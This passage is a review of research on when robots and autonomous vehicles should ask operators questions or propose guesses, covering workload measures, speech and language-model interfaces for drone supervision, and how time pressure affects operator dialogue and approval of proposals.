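At 80% accuracy, proposing takes an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for a question. Proposing saves time only if the system guesses right more than 7/12 of the time, or about 58%. If the system follows a wrong guess with "Which building?" instead of making the operator start again, that threshold drops to 37.5%.

Now suppose the operator no longer catches every wrong proposal but approves one in ten, and that each mistaken approval takes another 120 seconds to notice and correct. A wrong proposal then takes an average of 25.8 seconds to handle. At 80% accuracy, proposing takes about 7.6 seconds on average, barely less than asking. The break-even accuracy rises from 58% to 78%. If the operator approves one wrong proposal in five, proposing at the same 80% accuracy takes 9.7 seconds, and asking is faster. An operator who is rushed,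 or used to good proposals, may well approve more of the wrong ones.

Answers to open questions can be wrong too. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) includes this in a similar calculation for a robot that has failed at something and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. If asking costs 3 units, the robot should ask when its diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. At 40%, for example, the expected cost is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, while at 80% it is 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks. The threshold rises to 82% if asking costs 1 unit and falls to 24% if asking costs 6. At a cost of 10, the robot should never ask.

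If the cost of asking represents the operator's workload, this is much the same as the 2008 rule that the system should work out more for itself when the operator is busier, although someone still has to supply a value for that cost.

### Robots that ask when they are unsure

A robot also needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right, because the language models that now interpret instructions for many robots can be wrong with high confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with KnowNo, a system that uses a statistical method called conformal prediction.

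In KnowNo, a language model suggests four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option for "none of these". The model then gives each option a confidence score. Because the scores may be unreliable, the designers first collect about 400 example situations and label the correct action in each. They then set a cut-off that the correct action's score clears in, say, 85% of these examples. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that clears the cut-off. If only one is left, it acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

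Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. If the building north of the airport scores 0.7 and no other building scores more than 0.1, the robot goes north. If two buildings score 0.5 and 0.3, it asks.

The method guarantees the chosen success rate even when the model's scores are poor, provided that new situations resemble the examples and the person answers correctly. Examples from quiet patrols may not resemble an intrusion, and the guarantee doesn't cover a wrong "yes".

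KnowNo may still ask many questions. In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, it chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method needed help in 81% of trials to do as well. Without help, the model's first choice was right 62% of the time, so a robot that asked only when that choice was wrong could have reached 87% by asking in 25% of trials. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which handled the multiple-choice format badly, people made up for the weaker model by answering more questions. The success rate held, but the share of cases with a question rose to 86%.

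These results are for language models from 2023, and newer models should need less help. However, the method itself counts options and requests but doesn't measure the effort of answering them.

Several later methods aim to reduce how often the robot asks for help. *Introspective Planning* (2024) reports fewer unnecessary questions than KnowNo when the command is clear. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) lets the user limit both how often the robot asks and how often it fails. The robot also asks only if the possible meanings would lead to different actions. For example, if it can't tell whether a bin is for vegetables or for produce in general, it doesn't ask about a carrot, which would go there either way. This is close to Clark's idea of understanding well enough for the purpose. The method reduced requests for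 help by 5–30% compared with the alternatives.

*PACT* (2026) scores robots by dividing their accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question every other step scores 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.60. One that never asks and is right 65% of the time scores higher, at 0.65. All questions count the same, whether they take 3 seconds to answer or 12, and whether the person is idle or chasing an intruder.

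### Putting a price on the operator's attention

Other methods weigh the benefit of each question against a penalty for asking it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model estimate how much an answer would improve its final decision on average. The model asks only if that improvement exceeds the penalty. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned methods in 18 of 20 conditions. The paper describes the penalty as the user's cognitive load, but it is a fixed number per question that doesn't depend on what else the user is doing.

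In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) starts from a table of penalties for mistakes. The robot loses 5 points for carrying out an ambiguous instruction as if it were clear, 20 for carrying out an unsafe one, and 1 for asking an unnecessary question. If an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or ambiguous, the expected penalty is 5 × (1 − p) for going ahead and p for asking. The robot should therefore go ahead only if p is above 5/6. If the instruction is either clear or unsafe, the threshold is 18/19. Tripling the penalty for unnecessary questions lowers the first threshold to 5/8, so a designer could make the robot ask less during a busy period by changing one row of the table.

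Derner tested the method on written instructions, using three small language models. The method carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. With household instructions, it always had a significantly lower average penalty than the three main alternatives. In two new settings, a production cell and a mobile robot, it did so in only 9 of 18 comparisons, though it was never significantly worse. The penalty for asking a question stayed the same throughout each test, however busy the person might have been.

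When several machines share one person, the burden of a question also depends on which other machines are waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study software agents that work on separate tasks but ask the same person questions. They assign separate penalties to interrupting the person, the time it takes to answer and each task's delay. An agent can keep working while its question waits, and can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. An agent with plenty of other work may therefore do better to ask early.

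Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that ranks each agent's question separately is always best, because answering one question delays the others. In 864 simulated cases, their method cut total costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules. The method addresses the queues that lengthen waiting times when one operator supervises several vehicles. But the simulated person always answers correctly and is equally likely to be available no matter how many questions they have just answered.

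Only Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, estimate the burden of a question from people's own workload ratings. Their robot arm picks up food for people who can't feed themselves, and it can ask the user how to pick up an unfamiliar item. They had 106 people answer a simulated robot's questions, in some cases while doing sums or transcribing a video, and rate their workload on a modified NASA-TLX. They used the ratings to build a model that predicts workload from the type and difficulty of the question, earlier questions and whatever else the person is doing. The robot asks only if its uncertainty about the best action outweighs the predicted workload.

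In a trial with 19 people, the robot succeeded 26% more often than one that never asked, and it raised workload 47% less than one that always asked. This method comes closest to the 2008 rule, because the same question can place a different burden on the person when they are busy. However, picking up slices of banana is very different from supervising a dozen drones, and the model predicts workload from the situation without measuring it in the user.

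In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested requests for help in a task more like supervision. Twenty people, mostly novices, watched over a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, while checking the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts triggered by simple rules, such as the robot standing still for 12 seconds, and one with alerts from a policy trained on past missions. The training rewarded progress and penalised needless alerts but didn't include the operator's workload.

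| Result (average) | No alerts | Simple rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| NASA-TLX workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy led to the lowest workload and the most exploration, and both differences were statistically significant. But workload was highest when the robot sent no alerts. Participants said that alerts saved them from watching the robot constantly while they checked objects. A method that treats every message only as a burden leaves out the monitoring that operators are spared when they can rely on the robot to call for help.

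## Whether talking to vehicles lowers the load

The robots in the previous section ask questions in ordinary language, and many also take instructions that way. One advantage, according to the 2008 proposal, is that a single spoken phrase can replace more than twenty manual actions. An operator who says "send the two nearest vehicles to patrol the north fence" doesn't have to select each vehicle, open a menu and place the waypoints one at a time.

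Spoken commands also take work, because the operator has to think of the phrase, wait for the system to interpret it, check the result and sometimes start again. How much work speech saves also depends on the manual interface it is compared with. It saves a great deal if the operator would otherwise place every waypoint by hand, but much less if the interface has a "patrol here" button.

Developers built spoken interfaces long before anyone measured the workload of using them. WITAS, from the early 2000s, let a person talk to an uncrewed helicopter in a simulated world. The user could tell it to look at the parking lot and then the hospital, and the system reported events, such as a truck turning left. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) reports that nobody evaluated WITAS with human subjects. Robb and colleagues did test their own system, MIRIAM.

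### Asking an underwater vehicle for news

MIRIAM adds a chat window to the map and status table that operators use to supervise autonomous underwater vehicles. These vehicles have poor communication links and make many decisions themselves, so the chat is mainly for information. The operator can ask when a vehicle will be ready for retrieval or how much of a survey it has finished. The system also sends unprompted alerts, such as low-battery warnings. It uses hand-written rules, not a language model. Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2017) presented an earlier version as a demonstration in *MIRIAM*.

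Robb and colleagues recruited 16 people who helped develop the original map interface. Each watched a recording of a simulated one-vehicle mission running at eight times normal speed. The experimenter paused the mission at set points and asked eight questions in all, such as whether the battery would last until the vehicle reached its recovery point. After each answer, participants said whether they had found it in the chat, on the map display or in both.

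Participants used the chat for a median of six answers and the map display for four, even though they had helped to build the map display. On average, 85% of their answers were correct, which the researchers took as a measure of situation awareness. Participants who used the chat more also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.72 after controlling for how strongly each person preferred to think spatially. The correlation between map display use and score was -0.58.

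These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the chat caused the better scores. There was no comparison group without chat, and people who ask good questions may be more thorough. The test may also have favoured the chat, which is well suited to looking up the answer to a direct question. In the standard version, the displays go blank during a pause and people answer from memory, but these participants appear to have been free to look up the answers.

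The researchers didn't measure workload. The participants also had no vehicle to redirect, and the mission stopped for each question, so the dialogue hardly competed with any other task.

The chat caused some extra work. It answered 86% of queries appropriately, or 79% when misspelled and out-of-scope queries are included. One participant said it was hard to rephrase a question after thinking of one wording. Another found some alerts too wordy and some updates too frequent, though this may have been because the mission was sped up.

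### Speech, touch or mouse

The US Air Force Research Laboratory studied how operators give orders, rather than ask for information, in two experiments published in 2017. Both used IMPACT, a simulated control station for defending a military base. Operators gave orders by calling "plays" with a mouse, a touchscreen or speech. They chose a type of play, such as air surveillance, and a location, and the software picked a vehicle and planned its route.

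Seven people with experience of drones or base security took part in the first experiment, and six finished it. They supervised six vehicles for twenty minutes and could choose how to call each play. Most used the mouse. Two people tried speech, and one tried touch but didn't complete any plays with it. The mouse was also the fastest method, but the average difference between mouse and speech was only 2.5 seconds for plays completed correctly.

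Speech recognition was a serious problem. The software got about 22% of words wrong, even when operators used phrases it was designed to recognise. If errors were independent, it would get every word of a five-word command right only 0.78⁵, or about 29%, of the time. In practice, errors tend to cluster and a wrong word doesn't always make a command fail, but some operators had to repeat the same command several times.

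For the second experiment, the laboratory expanded the speech vocabulary from 84 words to 322, slightly enlarged the touch targets and doubled the number of vehicles to twelve. Eight operators each completed two one-hour missions. They called 388 plays, only three of them by speech and none by touch. Some operators gave a spoken command but didn't confirm it straight away, and plays called by speech took an average of 14 minutes to complete. The error rate was still 23% for expected phrases, and it was 34% for everything the operators said.

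The same operators did use speech to ask questions. If a commander asked how long it would take to get vehicles to a certain gate, for example, the operators got most of the information they needed by asking the system aloud, despite its poor speech recognition.

Neither experiment was a strictly controlled comparison of the three methods, because operators chose which to use and the touchscreen often failed to register their fingers. An earlier experiment by Levulis and colleagues did compare separate conditions. Participants supervising three drones and two crewed helicopters performed better and reported lower workload with touch, or with touch and speech together, than with speech alone. Their tasks were mostly monitoring and reporting, such as classifying photographs.

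### What the twenty actions are compared with

Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2017, so the error rates are out of date. But another reason to prefer the mouse was that the plays had already removed many of the manual actions that speech was supposed to replace. Operators needed significantly fewer clicks with IMPACT than with a comparison system that had no plays.

In an invented example, ordering a patrol takes 20 clicks on an old interface and 5 on a menu of plays, at one second per click. Speaking the order takes 4 seconds. With each method, the operator then spends another 5 seconds checking the route on the map. The total is 25 seconds for the old interface, 10 for the menu and 9 for speech, provided that the system interprets the order correctly the first time. If it gets a fraction q of spoken orders wrong, and the operator has to repeat both steps each time, then:

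average time for speech = 9 ÷ (1 − q)

Speech is faster than the old interface unless more than 64% of spoken orders fail, but it is faster than the menu only if fewer than 10% fail. Most of the time saved comes from delegating the details, which an operator can do with a phrase or a button. Speech has a clearer advantage when an order is too unusual to have its own button.

### Systems shown and systems tested

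Language models have largely removed the need for a fixed vocabulary. In the 2020 paper *Human swarm interaction using plays, audibles, and a virtual spokesperson*, Chaffey, Artstein and colleagues had 31 participants evacuate a simulated town threatened by wildfire by talking to a virtual agent that spoke for ten drones and a ground vehicle. Two people in a control room still had to interpret what the participants said and enter the commands. One purpose of the study was to collect speech that could later train software to do this work.

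Language models can now do much of that interpreting, but developers often present interfaces built on them without testing whether they make an operator's work easier. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) notes that an earlier language-model interface for a team of drones was presented without human studies. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a survey, covers several ways for people to intervene, from approving plans in advance to answering a robot's request for help. None of the studies it covers measured how the operator's load changes as the team grows.

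Requiring the operator's approval is a common safeguard. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026) describes five language-model agents that turn an operator's command into tasks for several drones. The operator can preview the tasks and must approve them before the drones act. This protects against misunderstood commands but adds a check to every command, even simple ones.

Some user studies don't involve operating a vehicle. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with a background in drones or robots watched video clips of tasks and compared the results of different systems. They preferred the new system overall, though less strongly for complex tasks, where it was slower. The participants didn't have to compose orders or notice when the system misinterpreted one.

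*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) had seven people rate the workload of simulated drone work with and without an AI assistant. It used only three of the six NASA-TLX scales (mental demand, effort and frustration), so its scores aren't comparable with full NASA-TLX results.

### Giving orders through a language model

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, tested their system on ten drone operators with varying experience. Each operator coordinated three simulated drones, one mapping a disaster zone, one searching for survivors and one relaying communications. Each tried four methods in ten different scenes, making 400 trials in all.

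In one method, operators wrote and debugged the mission program themselves, and in another, a basic language model wrote it. The other two used the researchers' full system, which gave the model rescue tactics, drone specifications and worked examples. One of these carried out its first plan immediately, while the other showed the plan to the operator, who could correct it in plain language.

| Result | Operator writes code | Basic model | Full system, no review | Full system, with review |
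|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful missions | 87% | 11% | 62% | 94% |
| Average mission time | 1,295 s | 393 s | 387 s | 463 s |
| NASA-TLX workload | 71.2 | 68.5 | 42.8 | 28.3 |

The full system with review was 64% faster than writing Python code. Ji and colleagues call this an improvement on traditional command interfaces, but few operators write Python to direct drones during a rescue. A map with ready-made plays would have been a more realistic comparison. Workload fell by 42.9 points, or about 60%, not by 42.9% as they report.

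Comparing the full system with and without operator review is more informative. Review added an average of 76 seconds to a mission and raised the success rate from 62% to 94%. Operators could use information the model didn't have, for example by telling it to avoid the northwest quadrant after a weather alert. Without review, 19% of missions failed because a drone flew into a wind zone that had appeared after the mission began.

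It is less clear whether review raised or lowered workload, because the paper's results table and text disagree. The table gives a score of 28.3 with review and 42.8 without it. The text reverses these scores and attributes the increase to the burden of giving feedback. If the table is right, operators may have found correcting a plan easier than seeing it fail. If the text is right, reviewing plans raised workload by about half.

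The effects of language and automation are also hard to separate in *DiffusionCinema* (2026), in which ten people filmed with a single camera drone. Their average workload on the NASA-TLX was 58.1 when they used a remote controller and 21.6 when they wrote a description of the shot and the drone flew itself. Frustration fell from 54.5 to 14.0. However, choosing a preset shot from a menu might have reduced workload just as much, because the software would still have done the flying.

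In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one operator supervised 40 simulated robots at a chemical plant. A language model proposes the steps for each task, and formal rules exclude sequences that would break the mission's requirements, for example by putting steps in the wrong order. The system asks the operator for confirmation or guidance only at certain events. The researchers report 77% fewer operator interventions and 49% less physiological stress.

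Although the system had taken over much of the planning, the operator still performed 140 interface operations in one 11-minute mission, or one every 4.7 seconds on average. The most frequent were identifying and verifying things the robots had detected, followed by helping to generate plans.

### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of language. Twenty people, mostly with a computer science background, used a chatbot and a dashboard to access the same simulated factory data. With each interface, they looked up a fact in one task and solved a problem in another, such as choosing the best sequence of machines for an urgent order. They filled in a raw NASA-TLX after each task.

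Workload was lower with the chatbot than with the dashboard on all four tasks, but the difference was statistically significant only on the first, a look-up task, where it was about 9 points. Participants using the chatbot took about 41% less time on that task and 46% less on one of the problem-solving tasks. The dashboard was slightly faster on the other two tasks, but not significantly. Answers were significantly more accurate with the chatbot on only one task. Each comparison included just ten people per interface, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences.

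The participants' preferences were much clearer. When asked which interface they would use if speed mattered, 15 chose the chatbot and 3 the dashboard. For a direct answer, 14 chose the chatbot and 2 the dashboard. But if they needed to be confident in the answer, 18 chose the dashboard and nobody chose the chatbot. In each case, the rest said both.

Interviews help explain the difference. Participants liked getting an answer without finding the right view, remembering numbers and comparing them. But some doubted the chatbot's answers and asked the same question again to see whether the answer would change. On the dashboard, they could inspect the underlying figures. A quick answer can therefore lead to extra checking, particularly if the interface doesn't show where the answer came from.

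The dashboard also had an advantage for people who didn't yet know what to ask. This matters in supervision because the longest waits in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment happened when operators noticed problems late. A chatbot that only answers questions can't help with a problem the operator hasn't noticed, whereas a map or an alert might.

The factory data never changed during a task, and participants had nothing else to supervise. The chatbot used GPT-4o in sessions held in the first half of 2025. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but an operator would still need some way to tell which answers were wrong.

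### Looking at the advice instead of the scene

Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, measured how advice from a language model affected what people looked at. Thirteen participants moved through a maze of rooms on a screen, rescuing victims whose health worsened with every step. Each did three trials of up to fifteen minutes, two with advice available and one without. Pressing a key brought up written directions and showed the victims' health for five seconds.

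With advice, participants rescued more victims per step and earned more points, but they didn't save significantly more victims in total. They spent less time looking at the game and more looking at the chat, and the drop was about twice the increase. Their pupil size also varied more, which the researchers interpret as a sign of higher mental load or arousal.

People who scored higher on tests of attention and visual search looked at the game more while using the advice. Oveisi and Manjunatha call them experts, although the classification was not based on experience of rescue work, and suggest that they were checking the advice against the scene. The benefit of the advice is hard to attribute to language, because the key press that brought up the advice also revealed health information that was otherwise hidden. A simple health bar might have produced some of the same improvement.

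### Talking to Gemini while driving

Spoken dialogue reduces competition for the operator's eyes, but the operator still has to listen, think and reply. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) measured this load on public roads in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*. They recruited 32 drivers in Maryland, later excluding six, and had them follow a set route while talking to Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant, about topics of their choice. Three of the five researchers work for the consultancy Exponent and two for Google.

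The researchers measured spare attention with a small device that vibrated against the driver's collarbone every three to five seconds. The driver had to press a switch on one finger within 2.5 seconds of each vibration. Drivers should miss more vibrations when their other tasks are more demanding.

| Task while driving | Signals missed |
|---|---|
| Following directions on the screen | 28.7% |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% |
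| Gemini Live, single question | 44.5% |
| Gemini Live, longer conversation | 43.0% |
| Memory and arithmetic test | 52.3% |

Talking to Gemini took about as much attention as a phone call and significantly more than following directions. During longer conversations, drivers who responded took an average of 0.99 seconds, compared with 0.89 seconds when following directions. The attention required didn't increase as a conversation went on, at least over the first 14 turns or six minutes. With Gemini, glances at the screen were short, averaging 0.6 to 0.7 seconds.

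The drivers' median rating of mental effort was 1 out of 5 whether they were following directions, talking on the phone or talking to Gemini, even though they missed far more signals while talking. An operator who says that a voice interface takes no effort may still have less attention left for the vehicles.

Monk and colleagues consider the level of demand acceptable, partly because large studies of everyday driving haven't found more crashes during hands-free calls. One likely explanation is that drivers compensate by slowing down, leaving more space or pausing the conversation. A remote operator can pause a conversation too, but other vehicles may still be waiting for help. Conversations about a mission may also place different demands on attention than small talk, especially when they are about locations and routes.

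### When language saves work

Language is most useful for finding a specific fact that would otherwise take several steps to look up, and for delegating a complicated task in one order. It helps less with frequent, standard orders, where a button or a menu of plays can delegate just as much with less risk of misrecognition. The operator should also be able to see the result on the map, because having to ask again to check an answer shrinks any reduction in workload. An experiment that varied only the form of dialogue, comparing a language interface with a good menu of plays on the same automation, could measure how much of the reduction comes from language itself.

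## How time pressure shifts the balance

According to Saget and colleagues, dialogue should become easier as time pressure rises. Testing this requires a measure of time pressure and evidence of how people communicate under it.

### Time required and time available

Some researchers attributed workload to how long tasks take and others to how demanding they are, and both groups had results to support them. In *Combining time and intensity effects in assessing operator information-processing load*, Hendy, Liao and Milgram (1997) reconciled these explanations with a model in which load depends on the time an operator needs to process the necessary information, divided by the time allowed for the decision. A more demanding problem raises the load by taking longer to process. They tested the model on data from a simulated air traffic control task, using this ratio to account for both workload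 ratings and performance. *Operator work load* compared three measures on a large interactive computer system and found that the ratio and asking operators how pressed for time they felt were both significant and easy to use.

Suppose three alarms arrive within 150 seconds and each needs 40 seconds of the operator's time. The mission alone gives a ratio of 120 ÷ 150 = 0.8. In the same period, the system fails to understand four orders. If it asks the operator to rephrase each one, at 12 seconds a time, the ratio becomes:

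(120 + 48) ÷ 150 = 1.12

The operator now has more work than time. If the system proposes a meaning instead, each order takes an average of 5.4 seconds, the figure calculated earlier for a system that guesses right 80% of the time. The ratio is then:

(120 + 21.6) ÷ 150 = 0.94

These invented numbers illustrate why the form of dialogue matters most when the mission nearly fills the available time. On a quiet patrol with only 15 seconds of mission work, the same four rephrasings would raise the ratio from 0.1 to 0.42, still leaving the operator time to spare.

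Load climbs steeply near 1, partly because work arrives unevenly. At a ratio of 0.5, the operator is free half the time and can often deal with a new alarm at once. At 0.9, the operator is nearly always busy, and one long job delays everything behind it. In the simplest model from queueing theory, jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, and the average wait before the operator starts on a job is:

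average wait = average job length × ratio ÷ (1 − ratio)

With 40-second jobs, the wait averages 40 seconds at a ratio of 0.5, 160 seconds at 0.8 and 360 seconds at 0.9. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the wait but adds only an eighth more work. The formula describes a steady stream of jobs rather than a single burst of alarms, but it is consistent with the 70% limit on busy time that Cummings and Mitchell cite.

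Operators can make up only a little time by working faster. *A Model of Human Response to Workload Stress* (1990) describes an experiment in which operators first did a task at their own pace, then with 80%, 60%, 50%, 40% and finally 30% of that time. They cut the time they spent on each subtask by 20%, but got no faster as the limits tightened further. Their errors stayed constant. If 20% is typical, an operator who hurries can handle work that would normally take up to 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times the time available. Beyond that, some of the work goes undone. With half the original time, for example, an operator at top speed would finish about 62% of the subtasks.

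By this estimate, the operator with a ratio of 1.12 could just keep up, but only by working flat out.

### What people leave out when they hurry

Several experiments have measured what people stop doing when they have to talk under time pressure. The best known is by Horton and Keysar (1996), and *Common Ground*, a University of Edinburgh course page, summarizes it. A speaker described a shape on a screen to a listener on the other side of a barrier. The speaker could also see a second, similar shape, such as a smaller triangle. The researchers told half the speakers that the listener could see the second shape too, and the other half that the listener could not. Calling the first shape "the big triangle" is useful only if the listener can see the smaller one.

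Speakers who could take their time used fewer of these comparisons when the listener couldn't see the second shape. Speakers who had to start within 1.5 seconds used them equally often whether or not the listener could see it. Horton and Keysar concluded that people plan what to say from their own point of view and adjust it for the listener only if they have time. Critics replied that speakers facing the deadline might not have had time to work out what the listener knew. The listener was working with the researchers, and so may not have reacted like someone who needed the information. Under either explanation, an operator in a hurry is likely to use names that are clear to the operator, whether or not the system recognizes them.

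Mental load can have the same effect as time pressure. Knutsen, Col and Le Bigot, in *An investigation of the determinants of dialogue navigation in joint activities*, describe an experiment by Rossnagel in which people explained to an adult or a child how to build a model machine. Those who had to remember seven digits while explaining adapted their technical vocabulary less to the listener.

Speakers often neglect the listener's knowledge even without extra pressure. In *Referential Form, Word Duration, and Modeling the Listener in Spoken Dialogue*, Bard and Aylett (2001) analysed 128 conversations among 64 Glasgow students, in which one student described a route to another whose map had some different landmarks. After the listener had said that a landmark was missing from their map, speakers simplified their next reference to it about as much as when the listener had said nothing. Speakers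 did return to fuller descriptions when they described the same route to a new listener, although they pronounced the names faster than the first time. Bard and Aylett suggest that pronunciation follows the speaker's own experience automatically, whereas working out what the listener knows takes attention that other tasks may need.

Howarth (2004), in *The Influence of Conversational Setting and Cognitive Load on Reference*, had pairs do the same kind of map task with and without time pressure. Under pressure, they cooperated less in establishing what they both knew and mentioned fewer landmarks. They still pronounced repeated names faster, as Bard and Aylett's explanation predicts.

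People in a hurry may also skip checks that take only a glance. *Let's you do that* (Bard, Anderson and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments in which people guided a partner along a route on a map that showed where the partner was supposedly looking. The gaze was simulated and sometimes strayed off the route. The guides could have used it to spot mistakes, but they usually relied on the partner's vague and inaccurate spoken replies and began correcting without first checking the gaze. Corrections that included a gaze check were less common under time pressure. Saget and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work for their ranking of dialogue strategies by complexity. The findings also suggest a problem for their interface, because an operator in the middle of a chase may approve a route without looking at it on the map.

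Time pressure does not reduce every kind of cooperation. Knutsen and colleagues found signs that people in a hurry want more evidence of understanding. They might be expected to accept less, since Saget and colleagues, following Clark, hold that time pressure helps determine how much understanding is enough. Knutsen and colleagues analysed 30 pairs in which one person told the other how to assemble a tangram figure. Each pair worked for two ten-minute sessions. In one, the experimenter announced the limit and gave the remaining time every two minutes, while the other ended without warning.

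Under time pressure, people used more words such as "okay", "right" and "got it", which usually mark the end of a step. The increase was larger for the person assembling the figure. Time pressure also made "yeah" and "uh-huh" more common when the partners could see each other's faces, but less common when they couldn't, which is closer to an operator's situation. The puzzles were so hard that 17 of the 30 pairs completed none in their first session, and this difficulty may have encouraged some of the acknowledgements.

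Together, these experiments support having the system do more of the translation when time is short, by accepting the operator's own name for a building and working out which one they mean. They offer much less support for dropping acknowledgements. An operator who gives an order in a hurry still needs to know that the system has received it and what it will do.

### Sending information before anyone asks

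A team can save time if its members anticipate what the others need. Entin and Serfaty (1999), in *Adaptive Team Coordination*, proposed that effective teams handle stress by moving from explicit coordination, with its requests and replies, to implicit coordination, in which members provide information without being asked. This requires a common picture of the situation and of each other's jobs. Teams they trained to make this shift performed significantly better than before and better than a control group.

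*The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) describes part of an experiment on training that Entin's employer, Alphatech, designed for the US Navy. Six teams of five worked in a simulation of the room where a cruiser's crew tracks nearby aircraft and decides which are threats. Two teams had no coordination training, two learned to anticipate teammates' needs and help those who were overloaded, and two had the same training plus regular updates from the team's tactical action officer. Each team completed a low-stress and a high-stress scenario before the training stage and another pair afterwards.

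The training had a significant effect, but the stress level of the scenarios had no conclusive effect on performance, and there were only two teams per condition. The results therefore can't establish that anticipating each other's needs helps teammates more in busy periods than in quiet ones.

The updates suggest a way to limit the number of messages. Once the tactical action officer had described the situation, the others needed to report only what differed from that description. An interface could similarly summarise the situation during a lull, for example that four drones are following two intruders and the south side is quiet. During the chase, it would report only changes, such as a new alarm in the south. Without such a limit, a system that tries to anticipate the operator's needs could easily send more messages than one that only answers questions.

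### Voice for urgent events, chat for planned ones

The best channel for a message also depends on how soon someone has to act on it. A 2015 doctoral experiment at Wright State University compared voice and chat in a simulated air battle. Participants handled urgent, unexpected events better by voice. They did better on missions planned in advance when they could look back at earlier information, which chat allowed. Chat also let them choose which messages to deal with first.

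Finomore, Satterfield and colleagues (2011) describe a similar trade-off in *Development of an Advanced Net‐Centric Communication Management Suite*. People monitored several communication channels with different tools. They were faster when listening to the radio but more accurate with chat displays, which also kept a record. The researchers' own tool displayed both voice and chat messages as searchable text, and its results balanced the speed of radio with the accuracy of chat.

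Both studies concern military command and control, not conversations between one operator and a system. But the same division between speech and text would suit many messages about vehicles. The interface could announce an intruder at the north fence aloud and put the time, coordinates and drone numbers on the screen. It should also keep routine battery reports off the voice channel, or an urgent warning may have to wait for one to finish. Chat can also delay urgent work under pressure. Many of the Navy personnel in Cummings's experiment answered waiting questions before redirecting a missile.

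### When a hurried operator says yes

In the three-alarm example, the ratio is 0.94 only if the operator catches every wrong proposal. If they approve one in ten, and each mistake takes 120 seconds to correct, as before, the ratio rises to 1.00. If they approve one in five, it rises to 1.06. Asking "Which building?" each time, at 8 seconds per answer, would give 1.01. With these numbers, proposing gives a lower ratio than asking only if the operator approves fewer than about 12% of wrong proposals.

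The operator may also have to correct a mistake after the 150 seconds end. For example, two drones could fly towards the wrong building for several minutes before anyone noticed, and the operator would feel less rushed until then.

Palada, Neal and colleagues, in *Understanding the causes of adapting and failing to adapt to time pressure*, give reasons to expect more of these mistakes. They had people classify items on a screen, varying the number and complexity of the items in one study and their number and deadlines in the other. They modelled each choice as a race in which evidence for each option builds up until one has enough. They identified three ways people adapt to time pressure: processing information faster through greater effort, deciding on less evidence, and favouring one answer from the start.

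Under time pressure, an operator reviewing a proposal could put in more effort, decide on less evidence or favour one answer. More effort need not make the answer less accurate. Deciding on less evidence might mean approving the proposal without looking at the map. Favouring one answer might mean leaning towards approval because the last ten proposals were right, which resembles complacency. Palada and colleagues studied how people classify items, which is different from checking a system's advice, so their work explains how mistaken approvals could arise but not how common they are. *Testing a Computational Model of Interruptions* (Knight, Palada and colleagues, 2025) applies a computational model to a related problem, the effect of time pressure on decisions about interruptions.

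Saget and colleagues recognise part of the danger, citing Crocoll and Coury's finding that trusting automation too much has the worst consequences when the automation recommends decisions. "Do you mean the building north of the airport?" is such a recommendation. The system could instead highlight both possible buildings and let the operator click on one. This might take a second or two longer than saying yes, but the operator would have to choose between them.

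One reply to the objection is to keep quick confirmations for orders that are low-stakes or easy to reverse. Suppose again that the system guesses right 80% of the time and that the operator approves one wrong proposal in ten. If correcting a mistaken approval takes L seconds:

average cost of proposing = 5.16 + 0.02 × L

This is less than the 8 seconds a question takes only if L is below 142 seconds. If the system is right 95% of the time, the limit on L rises to about 15 minutes. So a more accurate system can use quick confirmations for more kinds of orders, but no realistic accuracy would justify using them for one that could destroy the wrong target. The calculation also assumes that the operator always answers the open question correctly, which makes asking look slightly better than it is.

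Mitchell and colleagues' experiment shows what can go wrong when actions are irreversible. Some of its drones fired unless the operator objected. This design required even less of the operator than giving approval, but it led to more hits on friendly targets.

The stakes of an order can change during a mission. Sending two drones to the wrong hangar wastes a couple of minutes on a quiet night, but during an intrusion it could let an intruder reach the hangar where the drones were needed. High time pressure makes quick confirmation more useful, but it may also reduce the number of orders for which it is safe. A fixed list of reversible commands would therefore not be enough, and the interface would have to take account of the current situation as well as the command.

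### Agreeing on names before an emergency

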